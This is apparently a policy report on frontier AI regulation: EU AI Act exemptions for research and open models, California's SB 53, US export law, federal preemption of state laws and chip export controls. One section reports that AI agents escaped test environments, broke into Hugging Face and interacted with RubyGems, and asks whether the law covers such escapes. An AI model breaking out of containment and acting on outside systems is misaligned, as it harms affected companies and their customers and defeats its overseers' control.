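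Academic researchers have a different problem because they publish their models. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that this routine step could make researchers subject to the Act's duties. Major conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to release their code and models, usually on sites like GitHub or Hugging Face. Under the Act, offering a model as a free download can still count as placing it on the market. Neither of the Act's research exemptions clearly covers the upload, because Article 2(6) mentions only putting AI into service and Article 2(8) stops applying once the model is on the market.

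The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but Wernick and Meding argue that EU product law defines "commercial" broadly. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the classification depends on how regularly someone supplies goods and with what intentions. Even a non-profit's supply can count as commercial, though occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists do not. A doctoral student who uploads a model therefore seems fairly likely to fall outside the Act. A research unit at Google seems less likely to, because it publishes regularly and belongs to a company that sells AI.

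The Commission has also shown little interest in regulating small academic models. After a consultation, it raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOPs, explaining that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups or research non-profits and were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, but they make a case against a typical university laboratory unlikely.

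Article 2(6) exempts qualifying research from the whole Act, with no exception for the banned practices. Wernick and Meding therefore go too far when they write that the research exemptions don't cover those practices, and that even in-house research on, say, emotion recognition could be illegal. The exemption for open-source systems, however, does not cover banned practices.

The exemptions are least clear for general-purpose models. The Act's definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The preamble gives scientists further assurances, but these aren't binding. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, notes that stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on using the exemptions.

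### Whether a test that escapes is still a test

The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 because it found the documents they had volunteered about the escapes insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in its first requests to developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story and raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes.

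Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU's AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). On his reading, an agent that escapes during development hasn't gone into service, because nobody supplied it to anyone. The Act's structure supports this reading. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

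The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It says the Hugging Face break-in did affect the EU market, because the company operates worldwide and the incident reached customers in the EU.

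The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but the text only weakly supports it. The research exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service, both of which are deliberate acts. The Commission has two better arguments.

The Commission could use the clause about real-world testing to argue that a test stops being a laboratory test once the agents are on the open internet. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside one.

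The other relies on what counts as the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the initial training on a huge body of data. Anything the developer later builds from that run counts as the same model, before or after release, and the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout. If a company sells a model in the EU, trains it further to improve its hacking, and loses control of the improved version in a test, the guidelines treat that version as the model already on the market. The exemption for work before release therefore wouldn't help the company. It would have a much stronger defence if the escaped model came from a new pre-training run and hadn't yet been released. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore depend on which models were in the tests.

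Both companies also signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The signatory's report to the AI Office must describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories must also report serious incidents, including cyberattacks, throughout the model's life.

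The Code is stricter on release than on internal use, because a model still in development normally doesn't need the full risk assessment. A voluntary code also can't extend the Act. If the Court of Justice held that the Act doesn't apply to unreleased models, the Commission could hardly fine a company for breaking the Code's rules on them.

The Commission has already acted on its broader reading. Soares reports that it found OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May 2026, when models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the planned investigations went further in December than the official had in October, saying the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.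 Unlike the October theory, which requires an effect on the EU market, this one could apply to a careless experiment that did no damage in Europe, which is harder to reconcile with Article 2(8). The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, and the decision to open formal cases could slip to January.

MLex (2026) reported in September that some lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the Act needs an update to cover models in testing. A Commission spokesperson said that month that the EU already had "everything in place". An amendment would settle the question faster than a court case, but a broad one could burden harmless experiments. A narrower one could keep the exemption and add a duty to contain any model above the threshold for systemic risk.

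### Open models in the EU

A developer of an open model publishes the model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. The AI Act partly exempts such developers from its rules. A provider of an open general-purpose model doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that a published model is already fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it trained on.

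A model qualifies only if its provider publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use, and lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. Many models that their makers call open don't meet these conditions.

| Licence or business practice | Effect on the exemption, under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the creator | Keeps it |
| Users must share modified versions on similar terms | Keeps it |
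| Proportionate limits on uses that seriously endanger safety or rights | Keeps it |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Loses it |
| Extra licence for companies with very many users | Loses it |
| Model available only on the provider's own site, with paid access or advertising | Loses it |

Meta's licences for its Llama models have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, so those models would not qualify for the open-source exemption. The rule on research licences also creates a risk for academics. Wernick and Meding advise researchers who want to stay outside the Act to let people use a published model for research only. But a university that does this with a general-purpose model gives up the open-source exemption, so if a court decides that the upload was commercial, the university has the full set of basic duties. Wernick and Meding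 concede that their advice doesn't suit general-purpose models well.

BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 by a large international group of volunteers, shows how an academic project could come within these rules. It has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives 3.9×10^23 FLOPs, about four times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission would usually treat the coordinator of such a consortium as the provider, while the site that hosts the model has no duties as its developer. BLOOM's licence forbids a list of harmful uses, so the exemption for a similar model today would depend on whether those limits were proportionate.

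The exemption ends when a model reaches the top tier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the top tier's duties also apply to open models. This makes sense because openness reduces secrecy, while the top tier's rules are meant to reduce danger. Publishing the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon increases the danger.

Open developers may find the top tier's requirements harder to meet than closed developers do. The Code requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, given how the developer distributes the model. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and block abusive users. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. However, the Code relaxes one requirement by ending the duty to protect the weights from theft once they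 are public.

### Universities and public computing in California

SB 53 has no exemption for universities, non-profits or open models. Its definition of a frontier developer covers any "person", so a private university such as Stanford would qualify if it trained a large enough model. It is less clear whether the law covers the University of California, because California's courts are reluctant to apply general words like "person" to public bodies when this would interfere with those bodies' work.

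A university is unlikely to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations soon. At the speed used earlier, 10^15 operations a second, a training run of that size takes about 28 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, one successful run would cost about $56 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. A well-funded non-profit could afford that, and OpenAI began as a non-profit.

A big university that crossed the threshold would probably face the full set of duties. The $500 million revenue test counts tuition and hospital fees, not just revenue from AI, so Stanford would then have to publish a safety framework.

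SB 53 is less strict about cooperation between laboratories. A developer must publish its report when it deploys a new model, but giving the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore let university researchers test an unreleased model without publishing the report, but it must publish the report if it puts the weights online for everyone.

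California also avoids the EU's dispute about when the law begins to apply, because its duties don't depend on placing a model on the market. The frameworks and regular summaries it requires from large developers cover internal use, so a company can't avoid these duties by saying that a model was only a research prototype. California asks only for a summary of whatever assessment the company made, which is less than the Commission claims it can demand in the EU, but California's right to ask is much clearer.

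SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academics and others access to hardware that mostly large companies can afford. It would be housed at the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 members, including academics, labour representatives and AI experts, would design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. But the legislature has not yet funded this part of the law, so CalCompute can't yet offset any burden that the rest of SB 53 puts on research.

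### Published work and fundamental research in US export law

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items, don't apply to published technology or software, with some exceptions, such as certain encryption software. A talk at an open conference counts as publication, and so does a file on a website that anyone can visit. A company that posts a model's weights for unrestricted download therefore needs no export licence under these rules, even though a foreign army can download them too. The exemption for published material doesn't cover the weights of a closed model.

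US export law treats openness in the most capable models in nearly the opposite way from the EU. Publishing a model's weights can exempt it from US export controls entirely, whereas in the EU a developer gains nothing from openness once its model reaches the top tier. A government worried about foreign access would have reason to end the US exemption, but it couldn't retrieve models that people had already downloaded.

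The regulations have a separate exclusion for fundamental research that isn't yet public. They define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that the researchers intend to publish are outside the rules from the start. A professor can therefore discuss unfinished work with a foreign doctoral student without the licence that the rule on deemed exports might otherwise require. The principle goes back to a 1985 directive from President Reagan, which said that the government should classify any research it needed to restrict and leave the rest open.

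A university can lose this protection in several ways:

- It signs a contract that lets a sponsor forbid publication. A short delay, so that the sponsor can look for patentable inventions or its own confidential information, does no harm.
- It accepts security limits on who may see the results or, in many cases, on which nationalities may join the project.
- It receives controlled technology from outside in order to do the research. The exclusion covers what the researchers find out and doesn't extend to what they were given.
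- It sends equipment abroad. An advanced chip is a physical good, so it stays under control however open the research is.

The third case matters most for work on frontier models. A company might lend a university the unpublished weights of an export-controlled model so that researchers can study why it deceives users. The researchers are free to publish their findings, but a foreign student may need a licence to handle the weights, and the university might have to keep that student off the project. Research on open models doesn't raise this problem, which gives academics a reason to study them even if they are more worried about stronger models.

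### Foreign researchers and federal money

Export rules apply only to controlled technology, but immigration rules and budgets can affect a laboratory that has none. These aren't AI regulation in the ordinary sense, but they determine who can do the work. In 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo, which tracked researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS.

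A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the use of civilian technology by its armed forces. Another, in September 2025, required a $100,000 payment for each new petition for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker was abroad. The requirement was to last 12 months unless the president extended it, and universities had no general exemption. A frontier company could treat the payment as a small addition to the cost of hiring a researcher, but it was more than a university usually pays a postdoctoral researcher in a year.

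Funding changes have been less one-sided. For 2026 the administration proposed to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, by more than half but protect its AI spending. Congress rejected most of the cut. The NSF also leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which has given academics computing time since 2024. In this respect the federal government has done more for researchers than California has.

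### What researchers have measured

No study yet seems to have isolated the effect of the AI Act's rules on models, or of SB 53, on publications, open releases, staff moves or the time laboratories spend on compliance. Wernick and Meding analyse legal risk but don't count the researchers who withheld a model because of it. The rules are new, and any study would have to separate their effect from that of commercial secrecy, which also leads companies to publish less.

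The closest measured analogue is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. This is evidence that a general compliance duty can deter small developers, including harmless ones. It probably overstates the effect that the AI Act's chapter on models will have, because the GDPR applied to almost every app maker and the chapter applies to far fewer companies. It may be a better guide to the effect of the rules on high-risk systems.

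In 2021 three federations of European academies, ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, reported that the GDPR's limits on sending health data abroad had affected more than 5,000 projects with the US National Institutes of Health in 2019 alone. The figure doesn't measure how much research was lost. The GDPR has special provisions for research, but they didn't cover the way scientists actually shared their work, which is similar to what Wernick and Meding worry about.

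A survey of researchers in the United States suggests that security measures can affect many more researchers than the government ever accuses. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, after a federal programme had investigated academics for undisclosed links to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) reported that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. The programme enforced criminal law and covered all sciences, so it is only an analogue for AI export controls.

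A more recent poll by the journal *Nature*, in March 2025, found that about three-quarters of the more than 1,600 scientists who responded were considering leaving the United States after the new administration's cuts. Readers chose whether to respond, and those who were angry or worried had more reason to. Moving is also much harder than considering it, especially for AI researchers, because most of the leading companies and their computers are in the United States.

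## The federal effort to override state AI laws

All binding safety duties on frontier AI developers in the United States come from state laws. Congress could override them with a single statute, and the Trump administration has wanted it to since 2025. Congress has not agreed, so the administration has turned to weaker methods that don't require a vote in Congress.

### How federal law can displace a state law

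The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. A state AI law can fall in five main ways.

| Route | What it takes | What a president can do without Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | A federal statute that bars state laws on a subject | Only propose one |
| Conflict | A federal law that a company can't obey together with the state's, or whose purpose the state law obstructs | Ask a court to find a conflict with an existing law |
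| Agency action | A binding federal rule, within powers that Congress gave the agency | Press agencies to use powers they already have |
| Conditions on funding | A condition on federal grants that Congress wrote or authorised | Apply conditions that existing statutes allow |
| Commerce Clause | A court ruling that the state law discriminates against interstate trade or burdens it too heavily | Send government lawyers to sue, or to support a company that does |

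No federal statute regulates the safety of frontier models, so SB 53 has almost nothing to conflict with. A federal statute overrides a state law when companies cannot obey both, as would happen if the federal statute required developers to keep the results of biological weapons tests secret and the state required them to publish the results. Courts also sometimes find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, but that is even harder to argue where Congress has passed no law on the subject.

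A president therefore can't cancel a state AI law alone, but can make it expensive to keep. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made the first of these points at each stage of the campaign.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

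The first and broadest attempt came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have frozen rules on hiring software as well as rules on catastrophic risk. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate removed the whole provision almost unanimously.

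Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, relies instead on lawsuits and withholding federal money. It told the Attorney General to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, a team of government lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, it also denies states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money in BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. The order affects only "non-deployment" funds, roughly what a state has left after paying for the networks, so a state can keep its AI law and still build broadband. A state that lost the money could also go to court. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on grants to states clearly, and Congress created BEAD to extend internet access, not to shape AI policy.

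On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection".

The FTC followed on 1 July with a proposed policy statement, under which federal regulation would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. A valid federal regulation can override a conflicting state law, so EPIC's reply that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law is too broad. But a policy statement, unlike a regulation, only announces how the agency reads the law, and courts are free to read it differently. The proposal also applies poorly to SB 53, because it deals with the accuracy of AI output, and SB 53 doesn't regulate what that output should be.

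### The Great American AI Act

Two members of the House of Representatives tried the strongest route in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that offered a trade: Congress would adopt much of what SB 53 requires, and the states would stop regulating how companies develop models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue test for large developers. It would impose these main duties:

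- Large developers would publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.
- Any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million would publish a report on each new frontier model. Smaller ones would have no such duty, although SB 53 gives them one.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. (The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* wrongly has the urgent reports going to CAISI.)
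- Large developers would hire a federally licensed auditor, which would report every six months.
- Employers couldn't retaliate against any employee or contractor who reported a breach of federal AI law. SB 53 protects only staff who work on critical safety risks.

On paper, these duties are stricter than California's in several places. The draft treats any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the models that broke into Hugging Face were above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in, which SB 53 apparently didn't require. The auditors would also do more than those in Illinois. They would judge whether a developer reduces catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh what remains, so a company couldn't pass just by following its own weak plan.

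The draft's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same as California's. But the draft counts each day as a separate violation, while SB 53 leaves open whether a late document counts as one violation or many. Under the draft, a framework published thirty days late could cost $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the daily count might make the draft more lenient than the state laws, because it could cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That would matter only if a state court were willing to find several violations in one day.

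In exchange, no state could keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development means what a developer does before deploying a model, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still apply general laws, allow ordinary lawsuits for damages, and regulate what happens once a model is in use.

The trade is uneven because the bar on state laws would cover every model, while the new federal duties would cover only models above 10^26 operations. For example, a state couldn't require safety tests before the release of a small model that designs viruses, and no federal duty would replace them. The bar would also reach laws that have little to do with catastrophe. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, it would override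 California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a separate California law on watermarks.

The bar would apply at once, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. California could therefore lose its framework rule a year before a federal one replaced it. The bar and the federal duties on frameworks, reports and audits would all lapse three years after enactment, so the replacement might last only two years.

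### What would be left of SB 53

Within weeks, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, according to *US HB9925* (2026) from the legislation tracker LegiScan. The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the bar on all state laws about model development. It would instead stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. This narrower bar has no expiry date of its own.

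The table applies both texts to SB 53. The results are a reading of the drafts, and no court has tested them.

| Part of SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Mostly falls | Falls |
| Report on each new model | Unclear | Falls where it concerns catastrophic risk |
| Incident reports, released models | Probably survive | Fall |
| Incident reports, models in training | Fall | Fall |
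| Summaries of risk from internal use | Unclear | Probably fall |
| Whistleblower protections | Probably survive | Probably survive |
| CalCompute | Survives | Survives |

In most cases, whether the June draft would override a state rule depends on whether the rule applies before or after deployment. A framework mainly covers decisions made before deployment, such as how to test a model and whether to release it. The report on a new model is harder to classify because the developer publishes it at release, but its most useful part describes tests already run.

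It is unclear whether internal use of a model counts as deployment, because the June draft defines deployment twice. Its general definition requires a developer to make the model available to a third party. The definition for the bar on state laws leaves out the reference to a third party, so a company that lets its own staff use a model may already have deployed it. If so, California could keep asking for summaries of the risk from that use.

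The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous in a different way, because "new" could mean duties that a state adopts after the federal law, which would not affect SB 53, or any duties beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant the second. A court that found the word clear could ignore the summary.

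Under either text, Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI could continue, because it rests on general consumer and nuisance law. California could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act. But its case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued the same developer over the same violation, whether before or after California did. An administration that wanted to shield a company could therefore file a weak case to delay California's.

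The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power California lacks. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals on new findings. The Secretary would have to state reasons, and the developer could demand a hearing. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

### The court fight over Colorado's law

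Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the law that the FTC singled out, would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

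The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. It was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while excusing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

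Colorado's Attorney General almost immediately agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the judge approved both that agreement and the federal intervention within hours, Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

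The administration got much of what it wanted without a ruling, although the suit wasn't the only pressure on Colorado. Legislators had already postponed the law while they argued over how to change it. The case is also a poor guide to what would happen to California's SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination. A challenge to SB 53 would need other grounds, and the Commerce Clause claim would be the easiest to reuse.

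### SB 53 and the Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states had to rebuild their barns or give up the Californian market. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the pork industry's suit against the ban.

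A court applying *Ross* to SB 53 would first ask whether the law favours local companies over outsiders, because state laws that do are usually invalid. The pork producers conceded that California's ban didn't, and SB 53 doesn't either. It treats developers alike wherever they are, and many of the developers it affects most, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California.

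A challenger would then argue that SB 53 controls business outside the state. A company has only one set of safety practices, so a framework written for California also governs what its engineers do in Texas. All nine justices rejected a general rule against laws with such effects. But the Court distinguished an older case in which a state had directly regulated transactions between people with no connection to it. The pork law applied to sales in California, whereas SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California. A company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to Californians would have a real argument. A court could answer that argument by reading the law to require some connection with the state, and the law would still cover the leading developers.

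A state law fails the last test, known as *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case, if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Four of the five justices who voted to dismiss the case found that the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden. The fifth, Justice Barrett, thought they had, but concluded that judges couldn't weigh money against a moral interest in the treatment of animals. The four dissenters also saw a substantial burden, and would have sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the producers had stated a valid claim.

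SB 53 should be easier to defend. The pork producers alleged that farm costs would rise by 9.2%. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spent $10 million a year complying with SB 53, that would be 0.05% of its revenue. SB 53 also aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts have usually let states do. Judges can weigh those harms against money more easily than they can weigh the welfare of pigs, but the comparison would probably favour California. A challenger's best reply is that nobody can show that publishing a framework prevents a catastrophe.

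The current state laws don't conflict in a way that stops a company from complying with all of them. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's usual deadline. A direct conflict could strengthen the case for a federal override. For example, if California required developers to publish a test result and Illinois forbade it, no company could operate in both states.

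SB 53 is more vulnerable under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions about contested risks. California would answer that the law covers facts about a product and the company's own procedures, which governments have more freedom to make companies disclose.

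### The cases for national and state rules

One argument for a single federal law is that it would cost companies less to follow than separate state laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Even similar state laws differ in ways that add costs. New York and Illinois require large developers to file ownership details with state agencies, while California doesn't, and their maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. Companies also have to pay lawyers to track amendments in each state.

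Another argument for a federal override concerns democracy. A safety framework can't apply in only one state, so California legislators in effect make policy for people in Ohio, who can't vote for them. Catastrophic risk is also a national problem, and only the federal government has the intelligence agencies needed to assess some of it.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft comes fairly close to meeting that test for frontier models, but fails it for the smaller models that it would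 bar states from regulating.

The patchwork argument is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are much alike, and their heaviest duties fall on large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The argument is stronger for laws on hiring or chatbots, which vary more between states and also bind small companies. Yet the FRONTIER Act would override the laws that are already similar and leave most of the others in place.

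If the three state laws are nearly the same, the states would lose little by having Congress replace them with an equally strict federal law. They would mainly lose the ability to go further, which they have been using. Illinois, for example, added audits less than a year after California had left them out.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. Trahan had already begun to change the FRONTIER Act's approach. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force and the federal law would override weaker ones. A state's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline would plainly survive a federal deadline of 15 days. It is less clear whether a state law requiring faster reports about fewer kinds of incident would survive, and Broadband Breakfast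 notes that someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

A floor would also give companies much less of what they want from a federal law, because states could still add their own requirements. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, though she thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump can veto any bill, and the White House has asked for minimal burdens, so a Democratic Congress would probably need his agreement or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

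If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by 3 January, it will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The December 2025 order and its task force don't expire, and the administration can keep suing states without asking the new Congress. SB 53 remains in force for now.

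## United States export controls on chips, computing access and models

The US Commerce Department can forbid a company to sell a chip abroad, or to let foreigners use a model, without asking Congress. It has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In June 2026 it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models for eighteen days. The chip rules are public and detailed, but the order on models was a letter to one company, and its legal basis is doubtful.

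### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to control exports of dual-use items for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, which here means the information needed to develop, make or use an item. They still apply after an American item leaves the country, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to resell a restricted chip to a Chinese one. They also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, including the chips that Nvidia designs in California and a Taiwanese company makes.

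An exporter first looks up the item's code on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The exporter then checks whether an item with that code needs a licence for its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea.

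An export that requires a licence may still be allowed. BIS presumes that it will approve some kinds of application and deny others, and it decides the rest case by case. It can open or close a market by changing the presumption, without changing the control list, as it did for some sales to China in January 2026.

Other rules depend on who will use the item and for what. A product that can be exported to Japan without a licence can still need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and institutions it considers a risk, or if the exporter knows the product will go into a missile programme. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions.

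BIS can also notify a single company that a particular export needs a licence, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once and binds only its recipient, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or invite comments first. Nvidia received one covering its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, about six weeks before BIS issued general rules.

For a deemed export, the destination is the foreign national's home country. A company in Texas may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer designs that it can show a British colleague without one. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

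These rules carry much heavier maximum penalties than SB 53. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. A company that illegally sold $500 million worth of chips could be fined $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

### Which chips need a licence

The first general rule, of October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the data exchange and legally sold the result, the H800, in China, where the AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule. The new version dropped the test of data exchange and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

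TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations in the formula. Chips can do more calculations per second with less precise numbers, which have fewer bits. Multiplying by the number of bits largely cancels this out. If a chip can work at several levels of precision, its highest TPP counts.

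Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, can perform 74 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 2,368.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed below the limit. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. For chips meant for data centres, the thresholds are:

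| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP that puts a chip in the top group. The H20 falls just outside every row. Its TPP is 32 points too low for the third, and its density is too low for the second and fourth. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company by letter that it needed one. TPP measures only arithmetic, so it does not reflect the H20's memory speed, which is higher than the H100's and helps it run trained models.

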